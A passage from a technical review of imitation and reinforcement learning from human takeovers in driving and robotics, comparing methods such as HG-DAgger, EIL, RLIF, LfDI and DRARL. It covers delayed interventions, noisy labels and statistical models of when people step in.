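Foster and colleagues are more sceptical about interaction. They proved that, without further assumptions about the policy, it can't reduce the number of expert runs that a learner needs, provided the policy can represent the expert. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, reached a different conclusion by counting labelled states instead of whole runs. In their analysis, interaction is the better deal when

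C ≪ R / μ,

where C is the cost of an interactive label relative to a label from a demonstration, R is the largest total reward in a run, and μ plays the same role as u above. If R is 100 and μ is 5, interaction pays as long as its labels cost much less than 20 times as much as ordinary ones. On several of four simulated tasks, the interactive method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

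Li and Zhang assume an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. Foster and colleagues show that when experts act partly at random, the amount of data needed can grow with the square of the run's length, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Human supervisors are inconsistent, so the condition above is at best a rough guide to how useful a takeover is as training data.

### The missing labels before a late takeover

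Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s starts to drift and the driver takes over 1.5 seconds later. The car covers 25 × 1.5 = 37.5 metres with no corrective label. If it drifts sideways at 0.4 m/s, the first human action in the log comes when the car is 0.6 metres off its line.

The driver then steers back, so the log contains human actions at 0.4 and 0.2 metres. But the car is now pointing towards its line, whereas during the drift it was pointing away, so the right steering is different. A policy may generalise from similar states to the drift, but if it does so badly, the log has no human actions from the drift to correct it. More takeovers with the same delay would not add them.

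Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid. The humanoid was too difficult for people to control, so a trained expert policy made the corrections. At each step the researchers calculated the squared difference between the humanoid's action and the expert's. The expert took over when the sum of these differences over a window of recent steps passed a threshold, so raising the threshold delayed the takeover. The researchers then trained HG-DAgger on equal-sized datasets with three levels of delay.

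| Average delay | Reward (standard deviation) | Termination rate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4165 (194) | 2.14 (0.72) |
| Average | 3714 (310) | 4.33 (1.79) |
| High | 3343 (323) | 6.69 (1.89) |

When the delay went from low to high, the reward fell by 20% and the rate of runs ending early roughly tripled. The amount of data can't explain this, and the expert was equally skilled throughout. But a higher threshold also means that some small mistakes never trigger a takeover, so the test measures late and missed takeovers together, as they probably occur in practice.

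Zhu and colleagues also note that all the methods they tried can approach the expert's performance on this task with enough interventions. Delay may therefore slow learning more than it limits the final result, at least when some takeovers come early enough to label the start of a mistake.

The same researchers had people supervise cars in a simple driving simulator, and the supervisors sometimes intervened late without being prompted to. Sometimes they didn't react in time, and sometimes they could see a mistake developing but may have waited for the car to recover. In some cases they took control too late to prevent a crash. HG-DAgger would train the car to copy those failed rescues along with the successful ones. The researchers' own method, LfDI, instead uses the delay to infer which earlier actions were at fault.

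### Wrong labels and averages

Many policies that output continuous actions learn by minimising the squared error between their action and the label. Suppose that in some state the right steering angle is θ. Of the labels, 80% are correct and 20% steer 10 degrees too far. The policy then chooses the angle a that minimises

0.8(a − θ)² + 0.2(a − θ − 10)².

The minimum is at a = θ + 0.2 × 10 = θ + 2, so the policy steers 2 degrees too far whenever it is in this state, even though four in five labels were right. Adding more labels with the same mix would not change this result.

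Errors in opposite directions cancel. If 10% of the labels steer 10 degrees too far and 10% steer 10 degrees too little, the policy still learns the correct angle, θ. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested random errors in 100 simulated grid worlds by randomising each label with probability 0.3. The policies needed more data than they did with clean labels, but they still reached the performance expected of the supervisor.

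Minimising the absolute error instead would make the policy learn the median label. In the steering example the median is correct, so the bad 20% would do no harm. This method wouldn't help if most supervisors made the same error, such as braking too hard.

Averaging does the most damage when the labels contain two good actions for the same situation. Equal numbers of 15-degree swerves to the left and right of a stopped car average to zero, so the policy drives straight at the car. Policies that represent several modes (separate clusters of likely actions) avoid this. A diffusion policy, for example, starts with random noise and refines it into an action that resembles one of the labels, so it swerves left about half the time and right the other half.

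The policy also has to stick to its choice. If it picked a side at random at each of five steps, it would stay on one side in only one of 16 attempts on average. In practice, the first movement usually makes one side more likely, and a policy that outputs actions in chunks follows one choice for several steps. The problem is harder when a supervisor who prefers another strategy makes the switch.

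A policy that can represent several modes would still oversteer. It would steer 10 degrees too far about one time in five, instead of 2 degrees too far every time. The average error is the same, but the occasional large error may well be more dangerous.

### Imitation with weaker supervisors

Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the quality of corrections by replacing the human with partly trained policies of known skill, which corrected robots on three simulated tasks. When doing the tasks themselves, the weakest group of these policies completed 42–58% of attempts, depending on the task. The next two groups completed 60–80% and 68–94%, and the best group completed every attempt.

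Most training methods quickly reached a high success rate when supervisors were perfect, and imitation methods such as HG-DAgger were competitive. The researchers' own method, Q-OIL, did best when supervisors were weaker, and its lead was largest with the weakest ones. Q-OIL uses corrections as hints about what to try and also learns from whether the task succeeds.

The gap between the two best groups is wide, so the experiment doesn't show how close to perfect a supervisor has to be for imitation to keep up. Partly trained policies may also make different mistakes from people. A person who completes 70% of attempts might fail through haste or a poor view of the gripper, and these errors could be easier or harder to learn from than a policy's.

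The researchers also had four people supervise six methods on two simulated tasks. HG-DAgger again did worse than Q-OIL, but it learned something, whereas two reinforcement learning methods failed to learn in the time available. Imitating flawed corrections can therefore still be useful when the alternative needs more practice than the developer can provide. On the humanoid in *ROVE*, though, imitating all the corrections was worse than leaving them out.

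Zhao and colleagues compared a skilled operator, who needed an average of 99 steps to complete an episode of a task called Push-T, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. They trained HG-DAgger once with each operator. After an hour, the average success rate was 63%, but the confidence interval extended as low as 40%. Their own reinforcement learning method depended less on who made the corrections. With only one run per operator, chance could account for some of the difference.

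### Labels from people who are not in control

Some of these problems would disappear if a supervisor could review the recording and label the right action for every moment before the takeover. Laskey and colleagues tested this kind of labelling with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster.

Each student first recorded 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then trained the robot in two ways. In one, they recorded 40 more demonstrations. In the other, they watched half-speed videos of 40 runs by the learned policy and used a mouse to indicate what the robot should have done. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of attempts, compared with 40% for those trained partly on labels from the videos.

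Five of the students then tried to reproduce their own controller inputs through the labelling interface. Their labels had a correlation of 0.60 with their original inputs for the arm's rotation and only 0.22 for its extension. They had just done the task themselves, so they seem to have struggled because they had to judge an action without feeling its effect.

Poor labels may not explain the whole gap in success. The learned policy often got into awkward positions where it had to back up or change direction quickly, and these movements are harder to learn. On held-out examples of each kind, the policies trained on video labels had larger errors (3.4 versus 2.1 millimetres in extension).

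A takeover avoids most of this trouble, because the person moves the machine and sees the result. But the experiment suggests that developers may run into it if they fill in the missing 37.5 metres by asking drivers afterwards how they would have steered.

### Imperfect recoveries as extra coverage

A messy correction can be useful because it puts the machine in situations that tidy demonstrations miss. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a proof that adding small random disturbances while an expert acts can stop errors from compounding, without repeated rounds of feedback. Each disturbance pushes the system slightly off course, and the expert's next action shows how to return. The proof assumes the expert can recover from small disturbances.

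A driver who turns the wheel too far after taking over creates this kind of disturbance. The car crosses its intended path, and the driver has to steer back from the other side. The initial oversteer is a bad label, but steering back is a good label from a state that careful driving would rarely reach. When developers add disturbances deliberately, they can record the expert's intended action without the noise, whereas a takeover log records the driver's error as the label. Coverage of rare states is therefore a stronger reason to keep the later part of a clumsy correction than to keep the initial oversteer.

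Zhu and colleagues compared equal-sized datasets of prompt and late takeovers, and the prompt takeovers produced the better policy. They considered that late takeovers could also be useful because they start from unusual states, but any benefit from this extra coverage didn't make up for the missing early corrections.

Extra coverage can harm a policy that is too simple. Laskey and colleagues simulated a robot that was four times heavier in one region than in another. The human-style demonstrations stayed in the region where the robot was lighter, and a linear policy learned them well. When the supervisor labelled the policy's own runs, the data also included the region where the robot was heavier, and no linear policy fitted both. A large neural network could probably fit both regions, given enough data.

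Developers also have to choose how much of a corrected run to keep, because corrections alone can teach a misleading association. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) used demonstrations recorded inside a cage and corrections recorded without one. Training on only the corrections from each new run made the policy worse, partly because the policy could exploit the difference in surroundings. Training on whole runs with extra weight on the corrections worked better than training on unweighted whole runs or on corrections alone. Whole runs include the mistakes that led to the takeovers, but they also include stretches where the policy was doing well, which presumably keep the corrections from dominating what it learns. A car could learn a similar association if, for example, most of its braking corrections came from rainy days.

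Ending a correction too late causes a milder problem. *AutoIntervene* (2026) points out that an operator may keep control after the robot has recovered, which adds labels for states that the policy already handles. Across seven tasks, returning control automatically led to a higher average success rate than letting the operator decide when to return it. Corrections timed by the operator still improved the policy more than additional full demonstrations did. Corrections that begin after a mistake can also include recovery movements that a policy wouldn't need if it had avoided the mistake. HG-DAgger learns to reproduce these corrections, as *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes.

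### How a better policy changes its own training data

Each round of training changes which mistakes the supervisor sees, which is useful at first. Ai and colleagues compared collecting 100 episodes in a single batch from the original policy with collecting them in four rounds of 25, training the policy after each round. Success rates were higher with the four rounds, by 3.6 percentage points on one task and 10 points on two others. After each update, the supervisors could correct the new policy's failures instead of recording more examples of the old ones, and their corrections became concentrated on the hardest parts of the task.

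Corrections become rarer as the policy improves. Kelly and colleagues collected fewer human actions than planned in their last round because the policy was already avoiding unsafe regions by itself. In *Recova* (2026), where a robot learned to draw a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth.

The remaining takeovers may also come later after each mistake. Growing trust could delay them, although the evidence is mixed. Zhu and colleagues assumed that trust delays takeovers, and raised the takeover threshold as training went on. Training is also likely to remove the obvious mistakes first, leaving slow, subtle ones that take longer to notice.

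Suppose the first round produces 100 takeovers, 40 of them late, and the fourth produces 10, seven of them late. The late share has risen from 40% to 70%, so the new data contain mostly examples of recovering from trouble and few of avoiding it. HG-DAgger reduces this effect by keeping the old data. The two rounds together contain 47 late takeovers out of 110, or 43%. However, nearly all of the timely corrections then show how to fix the first policy's mistakes, and the current policy may make different ones. Giving newer data more weight would shift the balance further towards recoveries.

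Once a policy has learned to recover from its errors, drivers can also stop taking over before it has learned to drive well. If the car still drifts 0.6 metres off its line but now steers back reliably, many drivers will not take over, and HG-DAgger then receives no further labels for the drift.

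## Finding the mistake that came before the takeover

In the pre-takeover window, the log contains the policy's actions but no human actions to copy. Training can still use this data by making the actions that led to the takeover less likely, but this requires identifying them. Most of the actions in the window may have been harmless, and nobody recorded when the mistake began.

### Delayed feedback in TAMER

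A similar problem arose when people trained computer programs by pressing keys. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person watches a program act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER learns to predict this feedback and chooses the action with the highest predicted score. In one test, it controlled a simulated car that had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. TAMER chose a new action about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for a person to judge each one.

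TAMER therefore divides each key press among several recent actions. If f(x) is the probability density of a response delay of x seconds, an action that lasted from x₂ to x₁ seconds before the key press receives the share

share = ∫ f(x) dx, from x₁ to x₂.

For the car, Knox and Stone assumed all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. An action in the last 0.15 seconds gets no share, because people can't respond that fast. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

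TAMER's formula works well if delays are short and similar. Drivers' delays can differ by several seconds, so the same formula would assign a little blame to each of dozens of actions. TAMER also makes no update when the trainer presses nothing, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention. Most methods for learning from takeovers, by contrast, treat the absence of a takeover as feedback.

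### Expert Intervention Learning: a fixed window of bad actions

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, turned their assumptions about supervisors into a training method, EIL. It learns a cost C(s, a) for each action in each state, where a higher cost is worse, and its policy picks the cheapest action. The takeover log supplies three kinds of constraint:

- Automated actions well before a takeover were good enough, so their cost should be at most a threshold B.
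- Automated actions just before a takeover were bad, so their cost should be above B.
- During the correction, the human's action should cost less than any other action in the same state.

Training penalises each violation by its size, using max(0, C − B) for the first constraint and max(0, B − C) for the second. With B = 0, a good-enough action with a cost of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss, and a bad action with a cost of −0.2 adds 0.2. Because of the threshold, EIL treats actions that drew no intervention as good enough rather than optimal, so the policy can drive differently from the supervisor.

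Spencer and colleagues use a small example to show what HG-DAgger misses. At a fork, a policy can turn left into a region where the expert always takes over, or right into one where no takeover is needed. The expert always leaves the bad region the same way. A policy trained with HG-DAgger can copy this exit perfectly and still turn left at every fork, because the expert never had control there. EIL marks the left turn as bad.

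Researchers tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn in a building. They counted the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. They based this number on how far ahead the car's controller planned, which was usually much longer than the expert's reaction time.

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions after 223 human-controlled samples, compared with 311 for EIL. But its final policy weaved, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for a human driver. HG-DAgger was trained mostly on abrupt recoveries, while EIL also learned from the smooth stretches in which nobody intervened.

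The supervisor in this experiment had trained to intervene at about the same level of danger every time. In a simulated racing game, the expert was a neural network that scored similar-looking states very differently. EIL then mislabelled some bad states as good and some good ones as bad. Its performance levelled off early, and so did HG-DAgger's.

### RLIF: a penalty for each takeover

EIL still copies the correction. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well, so their method learns mainly from whether someone takes over. The policy's last action before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to cause as few takeovers as possible.

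The algorithm passes the penalty for a takeover back to earlier actions, so no one has to choose a window. On the researchers' real robot, which acted ten times a second, each step of delay multiplied the penalty by 0.99. An action that makes a takeover inevitable two seconds later therefore has a value of about −0.99²⁰ ≈ −0.82, ignoring any later takeovers, while an action that avoids takeovers has a value of 0. This difference gives the action that made the takeover inevitable a large negative advantage. Later actions don't get one, because by then all the available actions are about equally bad.

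A single takeover isn't enough to identify which of 20 earlier actions was the mistake. The algorithm also needs runs in which the policy did something else from a similar state.

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated supervisors of varying skill. Some took over with 95% probability when a separate value function rated the policy's action as clearly worse than their own, and others took over at random. In the results below, a score of 100 matches a strong reference policy, except on the pen task, where scores are success rates in percent.

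| Task | Supervisor's own skill | RLIF, takeovers based on value | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

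With well-timed takeovers, RLIF learned to walk properly from a supervisor barely able to walk. It also did fairly well at hopping with random takeovers, even though these provide no information about the policy's mistakes. Something other than the timing must have helped there, perhaps the 50 expert runs it started with.

These supervisors judged well when to step in, even though their corrections were poor. When Luo and colleagues made that judgement worse too, the walking score with the weakest supervisor fell from 103 to 67 and then to 34. RLIF therefore assumes that people know when to step in, instead of assuming that they correct well.

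The researchers' theoretical result has the same structure. Let V* be the best achievable value, V_exp the value of the supervisor's own behaviour and V_ref the value of the behaviour that the supervisor uses as a standard. The shortfall of the RLIF policy is at most

min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ),

where δ is how much worse an action must be before the supervisor objects, ε is how often the policy's actions differ from the supervisor's or the standard's, and γ is the discount factor. For DAgger, the first term is just V* − V_exp. If the best value is 100 and the supervisor drives at 60 but judges by a standard of 90, this term is 10 for RLIF and 40 for DAgger.

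The proof assumes that supervisors would never interrupt a system that acts as they would. This may be false for drivers, who tend to want a car to drive more defensively than they do. The proof also assumes that people react to single bad actions, whereas the robot operators in the eight-person study seemed to react to a lack of progress.

When a person supervised RLIF on a real arm, the arm learned to insert a peg with a 1.5-millimetre tolerance in 20 minutes, succeeding in all 20 test trials, and to unfold a cloth in 95% of trials. Almost every takeover in a laboratory is about the task, but drivers also take over for other reasons. A driver who always takes over before a motorway exit would teach RLIF that approaching exits is bad. RLIF also gives no penalty for mistakes that the supervisor misses or tolerates, so a policy can score perfectly while still drifting in its lane.

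### LfDI: asking supervisors how late they were

The next method needs one more piece of information from the supervisor. In Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), Zhu and colleagues assume that supervisors keep a rough running total of what the policy has done wrong. Each action has a cost c*(s, a) in the supervisor's mind, and the person takes over when the total over the last w steps passes a threshold α:

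c*(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c*(s_t, a_t) > α.

The takeover threshold, α, is lower for attentive supervisors than for distracted or trusting ones. If a drifting car adds 0.2 to the running total at each step, a supervisor with a threshold of 1 takes over at the sixth step and one with a threshold of 3 at the sixteenth. A single serious mistake can exceed either threshold immediately.

People can't state their threshold as a number, but they usually know afterwards whether they stepped in late. Supervisors therefore rate each takeover on a four-point scale, either straight away or after all the driving is finished:

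1. The policy made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. It made a significant mistake. For example, it would have crashed within ten steps, or it missed a clear opportunity to complete the task.
3. The situation was critical, and the run would have ended without immediate action.
4. The car had already crashed, or the supervisor took over but couldn't prevent the run from ending.

The scale measures how bad the situation had become rather than elapsed time. It has no option for a takeover without a mistake, so a discretionary takeover would count as at least a minor error.

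LfDI uses the ratings to compare short segments of driving. Suppose segment i ended in a takeover at a threshold of 3, and segment j had no takeover at a threshold of 2. The total cost of i must have passed 3 and that of j must have stayed below 2, so i was worse. If i's threshold were 2 and j's were 3, LfDI would draw no conclusion, because an attentive supervisor may have interrupted a small mistake in i while a distracted one let a bigger mistake pass in j.

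A neural network c(s, a) learns to estimate the costs from these pairs. If C_i and C_j are its total costs for the two segments, the predicted probability that i was worse is

P(i worse than j) = e^{C_i} / (e^{C_i} + e^{C_j}),

and the pairwise loss is −log P. With C_i = 2 and C_j = 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the network had the totals the wrong way round, the loss would be 1.31.

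A single pair doesn't show which action in a segment was at fault, but many pairs together can. If steady driving in the middle of the lane appears both before takeovers and in segments without one, assigning it a high cost would also raise the cost of the good segments. The loss is lower when the high cost is assigned to actions that appear mostly before takeovers.

A further loss uses the human's actions. LfDI adds a random change ε to a human action a_h and trains the network to give the result a cost equal to the size of the change:

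L_noise = (c(s, a_h + ε) − ‖ε‖)².

The full cost loss is the pairwise loss times a weight β, plus L_noise and a penalty on large network parameters. Once the cost network is ready, LfDI trains the policy from scratch by minimising

L_π = c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a_h‖²,

again with a penalty on large parameters. The second term is ordinary imitation and applies only where a person was in control. The first applies to every state, so the policy now gets a training signal for the seconds before the takeover.

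Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human supervisors on three kinds of road in their driving simulator. A run ended early if the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side. The table shows how often this happened.

| Road | HG-DAgger | EIL | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Roundabout | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Intersection | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

On the highway, the LfDI car also travelled almost twice as far as the HG-DAgger car, at a slightly lower speed. The EIL car was the fastest and always ended its run early. The researchers explain that supervisors had let many mistakes go on for a while before taking over, and EIL counted these as good driving. HG-DAgger ignores the periods when the supervisor doesn't intervene and did better than EIL, so labelling those periods wrongly can be worse than not labelling them.

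At the intersection, the differences were about as large as the variation within each method, and LfDI completed the task no more often than HG-DAgger (0.51 versus 0.52). The other cars in the simulator often crashed and blocked the road, which limited how well any policy could do. The supervisors also took over most on the highway, more than 2,200 times, so LfDI had the most to learn from there.

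Before each run, the researchers gave supervisors a target level of lateness. In further highway tests, training LfDI on these targets instead of the supervisors' own ratings raised the rate of early endings from 0.34 to 0.58. This is still better than HG-DAgger, but it suggests that careless ratings would remove much of LfDI's benefit.

LfDI also used extra runs without a supervisor, in which every crash automatically counted as level 4. Leaving these out raised the rate to 0.50. Training the cost network on the pairs alone raised it to 0.99, and training it on L_noise alone gave 0.84. The takeover comparisons are therefore useful only when combined with human actions that LfDI treats as correct. It assigns zero cost to everything the supervisor does, including the first awkward seconds of a correction.

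Instructing supervisors to delay their takeovers also favoured LfDI, which is designed for late takeovers. Its advantage would be smaller with supervisors who took over promptly, because fewer mistakes would go unlabelled.

### DRARL: tracing back to unfamiliar behaviour

A developer can also look for the cause in the behaviour of other road users. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, assume that a driving policy fails when another road user does something that rarely occurred in the policy's training. Their method searches each recording for such behaviour in four steps.

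1. A prediction model learns from the policy's training history how other road users usually move.
2. For each road user at each moment of the recording, the model generates 1,000 positions where that road user might be a second later.
3. If the actual position had a probability below 0.01% given these predictions, the method counts the behaviour as unfamiliar.
4. The first unfamiliar behaviour marks the start of the problem, and the takeover marks its end. If the method finds none, it discards the takeover as discretionary.

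In one case, the model predicted that a pedestrian would give way to the car, but the pedestrian sped up. The method marked that moment as the start of the problem.

The policy then trains in a simulated copy of the scene. In some runs the pedestrian repeats the recorded dash, and in others a behaviour model controls the pedestrian from that point on. This variety is meant to stop the policy from memorising one recording or braking for every pedestrian.

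Zhou and colleagues rebuilt 200 cases from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. Half involved a cyclist or pedestrian rushing across the road, and half involved an overtaking vehicle cutting in. They trained on fewer than 5% of each type and tested on all of the cases.

| Training method | Collisions, person crossing | Passed, person crossing | Collisions, vehicle cutting in | Passed, vehicle cutting in |
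|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recording | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Random starting point | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

A car passed if it neither collided nor got stuck. With a random starting point, the policy became so cautious that it got stuck in 39% of the crossing cases. DRARL reduced this to 18%.

None of the four fixed starting points tested did as well as DRARL's search. Starting at the moment of takeover brought almost no improvement, because the policy had already made its mistake by then. Starting earlier helped, but the earliest point wasn't the best. This is some of the most direct evidence that the period before a takeover matters for training.

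The evidence that DRARL can recognise discretionary takeovers is much weaker. The reported success rate is 92.5%, but the researchers measured it on 2,400 frames of ordinary driving in which no driver took over, and assumed that these frames could stand in for discretionary takeovers. The figure therefore measures how often the method finds nothing unfamiliar in normal traffic. Real discretionary takeovers may look different, because drivers often take over near junctions, in dense traffic or when they expect trouble, and unusual behaviour is probably more common in those situations.

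A per-frame rate also overstates how well the method would do on whole recordings. Suppose a recording contains 20 frames and the errors are independent. The chance that the method finds nothing unfamiliar in any of them is 0.925²⁰, or about 21%, so it would wrongly keep most discretionary takeovers. Errors probably cluster in practice, so it would wrongly keep fewer than this calculation suggests.

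Considering only road users within 20 metres raised the success rate per frame to 99.7%, which would leave about 94% of such recordings with no failed frames. But a car at 60 km/h covers 20 metres in 1.2 seconds, so this limit would exclude many real causes.

DRARL also can't find mistakes that don't involve other road users. If the policy drifts out of its lane on an empty road, the method finds no unfamiliar behaviour and discards a useful takeover. The same happens when the policy handles a familiar situation badly.

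### TakeVLA: describing the right response in words

The methods so far mark the policy's actions as bad or give it another chance to practise. A developer who knows why the takeover happened can also give the seconds before it a positive label. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with TakeVLA, a method for training driving policies that produce a short sentence before each action, stating what the car should do and why. The policy's action depends on that sentence.

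When a takeover prevents a collision, TakeVLA labels the preceding second with a sentence such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". It adds no steering or speed label, because the expert wasn't yet in control. The training loss for one sample is

L = L_language + (1 − m) · L_action,

where m is 1 before the takeover and 0 otherwise. The hope is that a policy which has learned to connect words with actions will brake earlier once it produces the warning earlier. TakeVLA then lets the policy practise in reconstructed scenes, with penalties for collisions and for straying from the expert's path.

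After one round of training, Gao and colleagues tested each addition on 220 simulated routes. Time to collision is an average over the road users ahead.

| Training data and methods | Driving score | Routes completed without violations | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 84.79 | 64.8% | 7.23 s |
| Plus takeovers | 86.22 | 68.5% | 7.56 s |
| Plus more urgent wording | 86.73 | 68.0% | 7.53 s |
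| Plus labels for the second before takeover | 87.25 | 68.4% | 7.99 s |
| Plus practice in reconstructed scenes | 87.79 | 68.8% | 8.16 s |

The labels before the takeover accounted for about half of the gain in time to collision but barely changed the share of successful routes. They seem to have made the policy keep a larger safety margin in situations it would mostly have handled anyway. After three rounds, the full method reached a driving score of 89.72 and succeeded on 73.7% of routes.

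The expert was a rule-based program with perfect knowledge of the simulated traffic, and no people took part. The program took over when the policy still had not slowed behind another car half a second after the program would have, when a collision was less than a second away, or when the car was stuck because it had missed its chances to change lanes. Every takeover therefore had a known cause and came after a nearly constant delay.

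A human driver gives neither piece of information. Tesla's four reasons for a takeover are too broad to describe a particular hazard, so a voice note would be more useful. If a developer guessed the wrong cause from the video, the policy would learn to give a false warning and might act on it. One second may also be too short for people, who can take several seconds to respond to a mistake that raises no alarm.

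### Windows that are too short or too long

Suppose a car spends one second pulling into a gap that is too small, and the driver intervenes four seconds after the manoeuvre began. A window covering the two seconds before the takeover misses the manoeuvre and marks only later driving as bad, though that driving may have included sensible braking. EIL would also label the manoeuvre as good enough, since it lies outside the window. A ten-second window includes the manoeuvre, but it also marks nine seconds of acceptable driving as bad. The policy may then become too cautious or avoid harmless situations that often come before takeovers.

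No fixed window of steps before a takeover suits every case, because the delay between the mistake and the takeover varies so much. When Zhu and colleagues adapted EIL for their comparison, marking all of the last 30 steps as bad worked poorly, and so did marking only the last few as bad and everything else as good. They settled on marking a state as good only if it was more than 30 steps before a takeover.

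Leaving part of the window before a takeover unlabeled is a sensible compromise. Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) did this in *ValueFormer* for a two-armed robot that makes sandwiches. They labeled the policy as failing from 1.5 seconds before each takeover and left the period from 5 to 1.5 seconds before it out of the failure detector's training data.

With these labels, the detector flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator took over, compared with 35% when it was trained only on mistakes marked by hand. Its median warning came 2.4 seconds before the takeover instead of 1.2, with the same rate of false alarms. This shows that the period before a takeover often looks different from normal operation, but not that the mistake began then, because the operator's takeovers also determined what counted as a mistake in the test.

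Sa and colleagues then used the detector to remove the moments when the policy was failing from its training data. The robot completed 17 of 20 sandwiches, compared with 14 of 20 when they only gave extra weight to the corrections. That difference could easily be chance. The robot also stopped picking up ingredients it had already placed, which it had done four times before.

A robot operator can sometimes avoid guessing the window. *WALL-SS* (2026) describes a procedure in which the operator lets the policy make its mistake, returns the robot and objects to roughly where they were just before it, and then performs the task correctly. The data then contain a bad and a good continuation from nearly the same state. The operator still has to decide where the mistake began, and the procedure works only where people can restore the scene, which rules out traffic and most broken or spilled objects.

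## Statistical models of when and how people intervene

EIL, RLIF and LfDI all treat a takeover as a sign that the policy made a mistake. The strength of that sign depends on how often the policy makes mistakes, how often the supervisor catches them, and how often the supervisor takes over when nothing is wrong. Bayes' rule combines these rates:

P(error | takeover) = P(takeover | error) · P(error) / [P(takeover | error) · P(error) + P(takeover | no error) · P(no error)].

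Suppose a developer divides the log into segments of a few seconds. The policy errs in 1% of them, and the supervisor takes over in 70% of the segments with an error and 0.5% of those without one. Out of 10,000 segments, 100 contain an error, and 70 of these lead to a takeover. The other 9,900 add an average of 49.5 takeovers, so the probability that a takeover segment contains an error is 70 / (70 + 49.5), or about 59%. If the supervisor takes over in 2% of the error-free segments, perhaps because the route has many exits, those segments produce 198 takeovers and the probability falls to about 26%.

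In the first case, unnecessary takeovers reduce the share of takeovers that follow an error more than missed errors do. Even if the supervisor caught every error, that share would rise only from 59% to 67%. Each takeover also becomes weaker evidence of an error as the policy improves. If the policy errs in 0.1% of segments and the supervisor behaves as in the first case, only about 12% of takeovers follow an error.

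A developer can get stronger evidence from what the supervisor did after taking over. If hard braking follows 40% of the takeovers caused by errors and 5% of the others, seeing it raises the probability that an error caused the takeover from 26% to 74%. But nobody knows these rates for every situation on the road, so researchers derive them from a model of how people choose what to do.

### Choices as evidence about a goal

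The most common model assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Researchers call this noisy-rational or Boltzmann choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, applied it to many kinds of human feedback, including corrections and switching a robot off. The probability of choosing option c is

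P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ that the person had. The reward function r scores how well a run serves the person's goal, and ψ(c) is the run that follows from option c. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option. It plays much the same role as a person's expertise in ILEED.

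The options a person chooses between are often implicit. Someone who switches a robot off could also have done nothing, so Jeon and colleagues compare a run in which the robot stops where it is with one in which it carries on. If the person chose to stop it, goals that are better served by stopping than by carrying on become more probable.

Suppose a robot is carrying a glass quickly along the edge of a counter. Stopping is worth 2 points more than continuing if the owner cares most about the glass, and 3 points less if the owner cares most about speed. The robot starts with a 10% belief that the owner cares most about the glass, and then the owner switches it off. With β = 1, the belief rises to 67%. With β = 0.2, which describes a much less reliable person, it rises only to 16%. How much the robot should change its belief therefore depends heavily on β, which the log doesn't contain.

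For a physical correction, the options are all the ways the person could have pushed the robot at that moment. The model spreads the chosen push smoothly over the rest of the planned path and compares the resulting path with those that other pushes would have produced. Jeon and colleagues also point out that people choose which type of feedback to give. By the same reasoning, a Tesla driver who pressed the accelerator lightly and left the system engaged probably saw a smaller problem than one who switched it off.

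An implicit set of options is risky because nobody observes it. If a developer assumes a driver could only let the car continue or stop it, a takeover just before a motorway exit looks like evidence that the driver disliked how the car was driving. Adding "leave at this exit" to the options would remove most of that evidence.

The standard way to combine several corrections is to multiply their probabilities, which assumes that they are independent once the goal is known. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead presents a method that learns from connected sequences. This matters in a takeover because a driver who turns the wheel too far and then turns it back has made one correction in two parts. Treating the two parts separately makes them contradictory evidence about where the driver wants the car to be.

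### A gate with an effort cost

Boltzmann choice covers which action a person picks, but a takeover log also needs a model of when they step in. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, built one from the probit model, a standard statistical model of yes-or-no decisions. The person compares the action they would take with what they expect the robot to do:

P(takeover | s) = Σ π_h(a | s) · Φ(Q(s, a) − Q̂(s) − c).

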